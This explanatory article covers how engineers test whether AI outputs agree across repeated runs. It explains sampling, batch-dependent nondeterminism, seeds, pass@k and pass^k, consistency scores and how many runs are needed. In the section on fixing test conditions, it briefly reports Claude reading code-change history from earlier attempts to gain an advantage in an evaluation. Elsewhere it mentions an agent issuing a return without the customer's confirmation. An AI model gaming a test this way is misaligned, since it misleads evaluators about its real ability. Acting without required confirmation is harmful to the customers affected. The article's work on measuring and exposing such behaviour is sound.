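# Consistency across repeated prompts as a test of whether engineers can trust AI outputs

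## What is tested, and why the same prompt gives different outputs

Engineers who use AI systems for calculations, code or design work often give the system the same task several times and compare the results before they rely on any of them. This is a repeated-run test, and each complete attempt, started afresh, is a run. The idea comes from the laboratory, where technicians weigh a sample more than once. The test appeals to engineers because they can check whether five answers match without knowing the right one. It is harder to judge how much a match is worth, because five matching answers can all be wrong. Large language models, the text-generating programs inside most current AI systems, also vary from run to run for reasons that often have nothing to do with the task.

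Take a small structural job. A prompt asks for the smallest standard European I-beam (the IPE series) that is strong enough in bending to span 6 metres under a floor. The beams sit 3 metres apart, the steel is grade S275, the floor itself weighs 3.5 kilonewtons per square metre, and the slab keeps the beam from buckling sideways. The prompt leaves out what the floor is for, so each run has to assume an imposed load, meaning the weight of people and furniture. Here are five invented runs, with realistic numbers:

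| Run | Assumed imposed load (kN/m²) | Bending moment (kNm) | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 (office) | 117 | IPE 270 |
| 2 | 2.5 (office) | 117 | IPE 270 |
| 3 | 3.0 (office) | 127 | IPE 270 |
| 4 | 5.0 (crowds) | 168 | IPE 300 |
| 5 | 2.5 (office) | 82 | IPE 240 |

Runs 1 and 2 differ only in wording and layout. One sets out the calculation as a list and the other as a paragraph, which matters only if another program has to read the output. Run 3 uses a heavier load but arrives at the same beam, because beams come in fixed sizes and this one had strength to spare. On another span, the same difference in load could change which beam is ordered. Run 4's arithmetic is correct, but its inputs describe a different building. Run 5 is wrong because it omits the safety factors that European rules apply to loads, and its beam can resist only about 101 kNm when the job needs 117 kNm.

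Some variation is harmless and some is material, meaning it changes what somebody builds, buys or signs off. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, make a similar distinction for AI agents, which write text but also take actions such as searching files or issuing refunds. Responses with different wording can be equivalent for the task, while database queries that look nearly identical can differ in cost or risk.

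### Consistency, accuracy and validity

Consistency is how far results agree across runs, whether or not they are right. Accuracy is the share of runs whose result is right. In the beam example, three of the five runs chose the IPE 270, a simple agreement rate of 60%. That rate is the same whatever the floor is used for, but the accuracy depends on the use, which isn't in the table. If the floor is for an ordinary office, three of the five runs are right. If it is for a hall full of people, only run 4 is right, and the majority answer is a beam that is too weak.

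A test is valid if it measures what its user takes it to measure. Counting matching beam sizes is a fair test of whether the runs recommend the same purchase, but a poor test of whether they are based on the same loads, since it counts run 3 as matching run 1. It also can't establish whether the beam will hold.

A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high is consistent but wrong. Someone who steps on it ten times gets ten matching readings, and only a known weight or a second scale exposes the error. In ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), accuracy includes both trueness, which this scale lacks, and precision, which it has. Precision is the nearest counterpart of consistency. JCGM's *measurement precision*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, defines it as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects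 agree under specified conditions.

The specified conditions determine which kind of precision is measured. Repeatability is precision under JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, where the procedure, operators, instrument, operating conditions and location stay the same and the measurements are repeated within a short time. Reproducibility is agreement when the conditions change. Electropedia's *reproducibility (of measurements)*, from the dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, allows a different method, observer, instrument or laboratory, or a long gap in time. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* describes a middle case called intermediate precision, where the procedure and location stay fixed over a long period but operators or calibrations may change.

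Sending the identical prompt to the same model five times in a row is a repeatability test. Sending comparable prompts, which change the wording or format but not the right answer, is closer to a reproducibility test. Sending the identical prompt again a month later falls between the two, and if the output differs, the cause may be drift, a change in the system itself over time.

The mapping is imperfect because a laboratory can keep its instrument's operating conditions constant, while the user of a hosted model cannot see most of them, let alone fix them. AI researchers have run into this problem. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to repeat 18 studies that used OpenAI's models, in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025). They could run five of the studies and fully reproduced none.

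### Sampling and temperature

The best-known source of variation is deliberate random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes new scores for the next token.

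Temperature controls how much the randomness matters. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of picking that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with a toy customer-support agent that has four possible next steps, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column below gives the chance that five independent runs all take the highest-scoring step, which is the first probability raised to the fifth power.

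| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny request | All five runs look up the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 10% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 2% |

The scores are the same in every row. At temperature 1, one answer is clearly the agent's most likely output, but five runs would all produce it only about one time in ten.

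That spread comes from a single choice, and a long answer contains thousands. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early difference carries forward. Once a run of the beam job has written "5.0 kN/m²", the moment and the beam size follow from it. In an agent, a different token can also mean a different tool call, which returns different information and leads to a different next action. One token can therefore change the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of actions the agent takes. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data agent that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries differ by a few characters but return different sets of people.

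### Why temperature zero doesn't settle it

Setting the temperature, *T*, to zero is the obvious way to remove the randomness. The formula would require dividing by zero, so software generally takes the highest-scoring token every time instead. In theory, the same prompt should then always produce the same text.

The same prompt can give different outputs partly because of how computers add. A language model's scores are computed from an enormous number of sums, and the computer stores the numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250. Rounding makes the order of addition matter. For example, on an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

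*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), refutes what had for years been the standard explanation: that outputs vary because a graphics processor (GPU) runs many sums in parallel, and the order of addition depends on which part of the chip finishes first. When a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times, the results match to the last bit. Some GPU operations do depend on which core finishes first, but a language model hardly ever uses them when it generates text.

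He's explanation is that the server saves time by grouping requests from people using the service into batches. The GPU routines, called kernels, split up long sums differently depending on the batch size, because the fastest split varies with size. A different split changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so the scores differ slightly. The number of other people using the server can thus affect the rounding, though their text doesn't leak into the answer. The user can't see or control that number.

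The differences are usually too small to notice, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied for first place and the rounding changes which one ranks higher. He's team gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A test that compared the texts character by character would give this model an agreement rate of under 8%, even though the texts first diverged over two correct ways to name his birthplace.

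In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then on a server that was batching requests. The first few hundred tokens commonly matched exactly, but after the first mismatch the texts mostly stopped matching.

The remedy is to write kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, a property that He calls batch invariance. With such kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. These kernels are slower because they do without the splits that made batching fast. In the Thinking Machines Lab benchmark, a job that took 26 seconds on standard software took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports cutting the average slowdown to about 34% in SGLang, a widely used program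 for serving models, and recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Making one request's output repeatable can also slow down other requests. When Gond and colleagues added a single request that needed repeatable output to ten that didn't, the whole batch had to use the slow kernels, and throughput was 415 tokens a second instead of 931. Their own system generates text the fast way, re-checks it in fixed-size blocks and rolls back any token that fails to match, which limits the overhead to requests that need determinism. In vLLM, the serving software that He's team modified, batch invariance is still in beta and off by default, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*.

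He's team could experiment on open models and their own servers. Applying their explanation to closed commercial services is an inference, though a good one. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which other hidden conditions (the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the precision of the stored numbers) also changed models' answers and accuracy with sampling turned off. The problem has persisted as the software has matured. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) still treats batch-dependent adding order as a central source of variation, and proposes rejecting AI-written kernels that show it.

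### Changes behind the model's name

Some variation comes from changes to the model or settings that the user never sees. A model name is often a pointer to another model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to "gpt-5.6-sol". A provider can redirect such a pointer without any change on the user's side, so two runs a month apart may use different systems.

OpenAI has offered a partial remedy, a seed that serves as the starting number for the random draws. The same seed should produce the same draws and therefore the same text. OpenAI also provides a "fingerprint" that changes when the company alters its servers' configuration, which OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says may happen a few times a year. The company promises only its best effort. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers the same feature on Microsoft's cloud, warns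 that some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and the fingerprint both match.

These controls are also becoming less available. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum reports that the company has deprecated the seed in one interface and left it out of the newer one. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7* lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic removed from Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer moving to that model asked what to use instead of temperature zero. For a growing share of systems, engineers can't turn the variation off, so they have to measure it.

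An agent's outputs can also vary because its environment changes. A live database or web page that the agent reads may change between runs, and fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this. A fair repeatability test has to keep the agent's environment fixed or replay a recording of it.

The last source of variation is the prompt. The beam prompt didn't specify how the floor would be used, such as whether it would hold desks or crowds, so different runs used different assumptions. No server setting would have supplied this information.

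### Why a fixed seed proves little

If the controls worked perfectly, the beam prompt would return the same text every time. This would show the engineer only that the system can reproduce one sample. If the seed happened to produce the answer from run 5, the system would recommend the undersized IPE 240 every time. The answers from runs 1 to 4 would still be likely outputs of the model, but nobody would see them.

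A more basic objection is that engineers can make any model deterministic, good or bad, at some loss of speed. SGLang's deterministic mode gives the same output for the same input and seed even at temperatures above zero, and a bad model run that way would be as repeatable as a good one. Determinism therefore can't be evidence that a particular model is dependable.

A fixed seed also helps only when the prompt is repeated exactly. ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* reviews work in which changes to spacing, capital letters or brackets moved accuracy by as much as 76%. A deterministic system can give one answer to "6 m" and another to "6 metres", and repeat each one reliably. Seeded runs are still useful for finding bugs, because they let an engineer change one thing and see the effect. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference outright, arguing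 that the spread of possible outputs is essential to these models. Whether or not that is right, a fixed seed hides the spread, so it is a bad way to measure it.

### Early measurements

Systematic measurement of this variation began with code. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave ChatGPT 829 programming problems, five times each, and ran the resulting programs on test cases. At the default temperature, 76% of the problems in the most affected set, and 48% in the least affected, had no test on which all five programs gave the same output. On about 40% of the problems in HumanEval, a popular benchmark, one program passed every test and another passed none. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but did not remove it. The models tested are long out of date, and the numbers are of historical interest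 only.

Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, tested how much variation remains when users do everything they can to remove it. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, then ran each of five hosted models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, covering subjects from accounting to geometry. Accuracy on the same questions still differed by up to 15% between the best and worst of the ten runs.

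The abstract also gives a larger figure of 70%, which is the gap between a score that counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right and a score that requires all ten to be right. Accuracy did not vary that much from one run to another.

The earlier preprint, Atil, Aykent and colleagues' *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), has the results task by task. These three are from the tests in which the prompt included a few worked examples:

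| Model and task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Right in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50% | 44% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76% | 89% | 34% | 38% |

The variation in the first row is almost all harmless, because the wording kept changing but the answers stayed the same. In the second row the variation is material, since half the questions got more than one answer. Longer outputs tended to agree less, as one would expect if each extra token is another chance to diverge. Atil and colleagues could only guess at what was happening inside the hosted services. But when they ran one model, Llama-3-8B, on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, the variation disappeared, which fits He's later explanation.

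The third row, which covers 100 mathematics questions, is the most worrying. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer in all ten runs on 89 questions, but was right in all ten on only 34, so it repeated the same wrong answer every time on the other 55. By the same subtraction, GPT-4o did so on six. These counts are slightly uncertain because software extracted the answers using hard-coded rules. Across all the tasks with worked examples, higher accuracy tended to go with higher agreement, but on this task an engineer who chose between the two models by agreement alone would have picked GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was usually wrong.

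## How to run and score a repeated-run test

Pasting the same prompt into a chat window five times and comparing the answers by eye is a weak repeated-run test. A better one has seven steps: choose the tasks, freeze the system, start each run afresh, decide what will count as the same result, run, score, and look at where the runs differ. Engineers have to decide what counts as the same result before running the test, because once they have seen the answers, they can easily settle on a definition that makes them match.

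### Choosing tasks and fixing the conditions

The tasks should resemble the work the system will get. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures are enough to begin with. Such a set is good for finding faults, but it is probably harder than ordinary work, so its success rate is a poor forecast of how often the system will succeed in use. An engineer who wants a forecast needs a sample of ordinary jobs.

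Each task also needs a clear right answer. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts should independently agree on whether an output passes. The beam prompt fails this test because two structural engineers could disagree about the beam if they don't know what the floor is for.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built simulated customer-service jobs in which an agent changes orders and flight bookings. They wrote each customer's instructions, watched an agent attempt the job, and reworded the instructions until they could find only one possible outcome. They then ran each retail job more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates. A later audit still found errors in 24 of the 50 airline jobs, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used only the other 26.

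Next, the engineer holds constant everything that could change the output: the exact model version, the settings, the system prompt, the tools, any documents the model can read, and the company that serves the model. Different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance of an international network of government AI evaluators. For an agent, the computer it runs on also matters. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the gap between the best- and worst-resourced machines on one coding benchmark was 6 percentage points.

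Engineers can record the conditions they can't hold constant. The minimal record in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) covers the task, the run, the software versions, the budget, how long the run lasted, how it ended, and the full setup, including when a human steps in.

A fresh run starts in a new conversation, with no memory of earlier ones and with files and databases restored to their starting state. Typing "are you sure?" into the same chat doesn't count, because the model can see its earlier answer. Data left over from earlier runs can give an agent an unfair advantage. Anthropic, for example, caught Claude reading the history of code changes from earlier attempts at the same task. Shared conditions can also cause failures. If five runs crash because the test machine runs short of memory, they are much weaker evidence than five separate failures, because they all have the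 same cause.

NAAIMES also recommends running a small trial before the full test, to catch bugs while they are easy to fix, and keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs.

### What counts as the same result

The criterion can change the score completely. In the beam example, runs 1 to 3 chose an IPE 270. Run 4 assumed crowds and chose a bigger beam, and run 5 forgot the safety factors and chose a smaller one. This is how the same five runs score under five criteria:

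| Criterion | Runs in the largest matching group | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | no two match | 20% |
| Beam size | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| Bending moment within 1% | 1, 2 | 40% |
| Bending moment within 10% | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| Assumed imposed load | 1, 2, 5 | 60% |

Three of the rows give 60%, but they don't all count the same three runs. Grouping the runs by assumed load puts run 5, which is wrong, with runs 1 and 2, which are right if the floor is for an office.

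Matching exact text is the easiest criterion to automate and usually the least useful. For questions with short answers, extracting the answer and ignoring the rest works better. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions ten times each. They called a model "sure" of a question if at least nine of the ten answers were the same letter. Such a test can stop early on a question if the first three runs give three different letters, because nine matches are then impossible. At a low temperature, one mid-sized model, Qwen 2.5 72B, was sure of 96% of the questions in a general-knowledge test. It was sure and wrong on 15% of the questions.

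Numerical answers should be scored with a tolerance. Anthropic describes a benchmark, CORE-Bench, whose grading software marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. The tolerance should depend on how large a difference would change what somebody builds. At a 10% tolerance, 100 matches 108 and 108 matches 116, but 100 doesn't match 116, so comparing runs with each other can leave it unclear which ones belong in the same group. Comparing every run with the median, or with a trusted reference value, avoids this problem.

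It makes sense to compare programs by their behaviour, because two programs can have no line in common and still do the same thing. The engineer runs every program on the same inputs and compares the outputs, as Ouyang and colleagues did with ChatGPT's programs. Different outputs suggest that at least one program is wrong. However, the comparison covers only the inputs the engineer tries. Two beam calculators that give the same results for every span from 3 to 9 metres may give different results when a user enters the span in millimetres.

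For agents, the equivalent of checking behaviour is checking the state of the world when the agent stops. Yao and colleagues compared the final database with the correct one and checked that the agent had told the customer everything necessary. The conversation could otherwise vary. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, extended the idea to comparable prompts. For example, a request for a booking "tomorrow" and one that gives tomorrow's date should leave the same booking in the calendar.

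An agent can reach the right final state through the wrong steps, which is a reason to compare trajectories as well as final states. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. This breaks the shop's policy, but the database still looks correct. Anthropic warns against requiring an exact sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers didn't foresee. A reasonable compromise is to compare final states and separately check for the few compulsory steps, such as the confirmation.

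Comparing assumptions works best if the prompt requires every run to list them in a fixed format. This would separate run 4 from the others immediately, but it wouldn't catch run 5, because a model that omits the safety factors is unlikely to list "no safety factors" among its assumptions.

Longer prose, such as a design report, is the hardest to score. Testers often have another language model judge whether two texts mean the same thing, but the judge adds variation of its own. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, broke down the uncertainty in a safety benchmark scored by three AI judges. The judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of it, and their disagreements over particular items for another 17%. Anyone using a judge should compare a sample of its verdicts with a person's and give it the same pair of texts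 more than once.

### pass@k and pass^k

Once each run is marked pass or fail, the two most common scores in the literature are pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all *k* succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k.

Suppose an engineer has done *n* runs of a task and *c* succeeded. To estimate pass^k, imagine drawing *k* of those runs at random, without putting any back, and ask how often all of them are successes. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*:

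pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

With 8 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to draw three runs, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only successes. So pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.467. The estimate of pass@3 is exactly 1, because only two runs failed, so any three must include a success.

Raising the observed success rate to the power *k*, which here gives 0.8³ = 0.512, is a shortcut that is accurate only when there are many runs. The tutorial *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) presents it as the formula for pass^k and gives an example with a 70% success rate, for which pass^3 comes to 0.343. The proper estimate is close to that, at 0.339, if the 70% came from 70 successes in 100 runs, but it is only 0.292 if the 70% came from 7 in 10.

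The shortcut's estimates are too high on average. For example, a fair coin lands heads twice in a row a quarter of the time. If we estimate that probability from two tosses, the shortcut gives 0 for no heads, 0.25 for one and 1 for two. These outcomes have probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so the average estimate is 0.375. The drawing formula gives 0, 0 and 1, which averages to the correct 0.25. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the general result that the shortcut overestimates on average whenever *k* is more than 1 and the true success rate is strictly between 0 and 1.

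With several tasks, the engineer has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Averaging the success rates first can give a very wrong answer. For example, suppose two invented systems both have 80% accuracy. The "even" system succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while the "split" system always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth. The even system's pass^3 is 0.51 and the split system's is 0.80, but averaging first would give 0.51 for both.

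In 2024, Yao and colleagues measured GPT-4o at about 61% accuracy on their retail jobs, with a pass^8 of about 25%. If every job had had a 61% success rate, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%. If GPT-4o had always succeeded on some jobs and always failed on the rest, pass^8 would have been 61%. The measured result falls between these, so GPT-4o was dependable on some jobs and erratic on others, which the accuracy figure alone couldn't show.

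Which score to use depends on how the outputs will be used. pass@k suits work where something can pick out the right answer, such as a program with a good set of tests. Without such a check, pass@k overstates how useful the outputs are. If the beam is for an office, the five runs contain a right answer, so their pass@5 is 1, but the engineer still has three different beam sizes to choose from. pass^k suits work that the system will repeat unsupervised.

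### Where to set the pass mark

Testers also have to choose how many runs must be right before the system gets credit for a task. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested how much this choice matters in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level science questions with four options each, repeating each question 100 times per prompt at temperature zero. They scored the answers against three pass marks: all 100 runs right, at least 90 right, and at least 51 right.

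The table gives the results for the standard prompt, as the share of questions passed minus the 25% that a guesser would get.

| Pass mark | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | +5 points | +5 points |
| 90 of 100 | +11 points | +8 points |
| 51 of 100 | +22 points | +14 points |

At the strictest threshold, neither model did significantly better than guessing. At 90, only GPT-4o did, and at 51, both did. The same answers were scored each time, so someone could make these models look good or bad just by choosing the threshold.

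The 25% baseline assumes a guesser who picks one letter per question and sticks to it. A model at temperature zero could behave like this on a question it knows nothing about, so the comparison has some merit. But a guesser who picks a new letter each time would essentially never get a question right 100 times out of 100, so "no better than chance" is a harsh way to describe a model that gets roughly 30% of hard questions right every time.

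The wording of the prompt also affected scores at the stricter pass marks. When Meincke and colleagues removed a line telling the model how to format its answer, GPT-4o lost about 9 points at the 100% mark and GPT-4o mini lost 12. GPT-4o mini also lost about 10 points at the 90% mark, but neither model changed significantly at the 51% mark. Results on individual questions varied more. Switching between "Please answer" and "I order you to answer" moved GPT-4o's success rate by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These were the extremes among 198 questions, and the effects cancelled out in the average. The average is therefore a poor guide for an engineer who sends one particular prompt every day. The models are now well out of date, but differences like these can disappear under a lenient pass mark with any model.

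### Measuring steadiness on its own

pass^k mixes up how good a system is with how steady it is. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a score for steadiness alone, which they call outcome consistency. If *p* is a task's success rate, the variance of its pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

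outcome consistency = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

and the overall score is the average across tasks. A task with a success rate of 0.8 scores 0.6², or 0.36. A coin flip scores 0. A task that always succeeds scores 1, and so does a task that always fails. The even system from earlier therefore gets 0.36 and the split system gets a perfect 1, with the same accuracy.

This consistency score should always appear alongside accuracy, because a system that fails every task gets a perfect score. The score also compares only passes and fails, so five runs that recommend five different wrong beams count as perfectly consistent.

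There is a further problem when the number of runs is small. Suppose a task really is a coin flip and the engineer runs it five times. The possible scores are:

| Successes in five runs | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.04 |

The average is 0.2, although the true value is 0. With *K* runs, the score is too high by 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K* on average, so the error is largest for the most erratic tasks. Multiplying the score by *K*, subtracting 1 and dividing by *K* − 1 corrects this. A single task can then score below zero, but the average over many tasks is right. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task and the uncorrected formula, so the low consistency they found is, if anything, an overestimate.

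They also score trajectories. One of their measures uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Say an agent fixes the same bug three times:

- Run A: read, edit, test
- Run B: read, test, edit
- Run C: read, read, edit, test

Turning A into B takes two substitutions, so the distance is 2/3. Turning A into C takes one insertion, and C has four steps, so the distance is 1/4. B and C are two changes apart, which gives 2/4. The average distance is 0.47, and the consistency score is 1 minus that, or 0.53.

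The other measure ignores order and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often each type of action occurs. The divergence is 0 when two mixes of actions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common, and the consistency score is 1 minus the divergence. A and B have identical mixes and C is only slightly different, so these three runs score about 0.99. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested also chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order.

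A low order score can be harmless. Run B tested the code before editing it, perhaps to reproduce the bug, which many programmers would call good practice. A high score can also mislead, because two runs that edit different files look the same if the log records only the type of action.

Resource use also varies between runs. To score its consistency, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation of each resource (money, time, number of calls) by its mean, average these ratios, and take exp(−average ratio). If the standard deviation is half the mean on average, the score is 0.61.

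### How many runs are enough

Five successes in five runs show, at 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above about 55%. A system with a 55% success rate would succeed in all five runs about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

By the same reasoning, if all *n* runs succeed, the lowest plausible success rate is the *n*th root of 0.05.

| Runs, all successful | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
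|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 22 | 87% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Reliability engineers have long used this calculation for physical products and call it success testing. Schenkelberg (2015) discusses a supplier who tests 22 samples without a failure. The last row comes from the documentation for the Python package `reliability`. As a quick approximation, *n* runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n*.

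A single failure means the test needs many more runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns AI controllers trained by trial and error, gives the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below 5%. At 90% confidence, a slightly laxer standard than in the table above, 45 runs are enough if none fail, but 77 are needed if one does, 105 if two do and 132 if three do. An engineer who hits a failure on run 30 and restarts the count from zero is cheating, perhaps without realizing it, because that failure still belongs in the total.

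Most tests fall far short of these numbers. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 44% to 97%. *AgentAssay* (2026) sensibly passes an agent only if the lower end of the interval is above the required success rate. With a 95% interval, an agent that doesn't meet the requirement then passes at most 5% of the time.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent and that the system stays the same throughout. Gupta notes that pass^k equals the success rate to the power *k* only if the runs are independent, and that real runs often aren't. If the provider replaces the model after run 40, 59 clean runs consist of 40 from one system and 19 from another.

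### More runs or more tasks

An engineer could learn a lot about the beam job from 59 clean runs, but very little about columns, or even about a beam with a point load in the middle. Certifying 20 different tasks at 95% would take at least 1,180 runs, and a 21st task would still be untested.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, put this into a formula. Let *B* be the variance between tasks, meaning how much their success rates differ. Let *W* be the average variance between runs of the same task. With *N* tasks and *R* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

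(*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*

Extra runs shrink only the second term. Extra tasks shrink everything.

The even and split systems are the two extremes. Both have a total variance of 0.16, but it is all *W* for the even system and all *B* for the split system. With five runs of each of 20 tasks, the even system's average has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 4 percentage points. The split system's is 9 points, the same as with a single run of each task. Treating the 100 results as independent would wrongly give 4 points for the split system too.

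On the tasks Zhou and colleagues tried, real models were much closer to the split system. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs for each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even infinitely many runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the most variable one. Treating all the runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as they should have been for measuring performance on these 99 problems alone. NIST, the American standards agency, calls performance on the wider population of problems "generalized accuracy" and recommends statistical models that estimate it along with the difficulty of each task.

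These figures come from short coding problems run at a temperature of 0.3. Repeated runs would be more informative at higher temperatures or with more problems of middling difficulty. An engineer who will only ever use the system for one recurring calculation needs more runs rather than more tasks, because the results don't have to generalise to other tasks.

It is still worth repeating each task a few times, because one run per task can't show whether a system is even or split. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) states that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per task to estimate *B* and *W*. The best number of runs per task is then the square root of [(*W*/*B*) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)]. In their data, *W*/*B* is about 0.28, so the best number is about five if writing and checking a new task costs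 as much as 100 runs, and one or two if it costs as much as ten.

Wording is a third source of variance, and Messing shows how to include it. The engineer writes several comparable prompts for every task and runs each of them several times. With *N* tasks, *V* wordings and *R* runs, and leaving out the terms for judges and temperature, the variance of the average is

task variance/*N* + wording variance/*V* + task-by-wording variance/(*NV*) + run variance/(*NVR*)

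The third term covers wordings that help on some tasks and hurt on others, like "please" in the Wharton test. To see the formula at work, take a system with 80% accuracy and invented variances of 0.100 for tasks, 0.001 for wordings, 0.019 for task-by-wording and 0.040 for runs. Here are three ways to spend 300 runs:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 20 tasks × 1 wording × 15 runs | 8.4 points |
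| 20 tasks × 5 wordings × 3 runs | 7.4 points |
| 100 tasks × 3 wordings × 1 run | 3.9 points |

The first design is the worst of the three for estimating how the system will do on new tasks, although people who worry about consistency naturally choose it. Messing found something similar on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty, and prompt wording accounted for under 3%. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as allocating the same budget based on a pilot study.

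The number of runs needed depends on the comparison. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports an audit of how many brands chatbots name when asked for recommendations. One or two runs were enough to tell different questions apart. The best estimate for telling five prompts apart on a single model, Gemini, was 56 runs, and the data couldn't rule out that no number would be enough. The likely reason is that the five prompts differed little, if at all, in their effect.

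### Reading the differences

The last step is to read the logs of runs that disagree and find where they first differ. Run 4 of the beam job starts from a different assumed load than run 1. Run 5 uses the same load as run 1 but gets a different bending moment. Both disagreements lower the agreement rate by the same amount, but a clearer brief would probably fix the first, while the second needs a check on the calculation.

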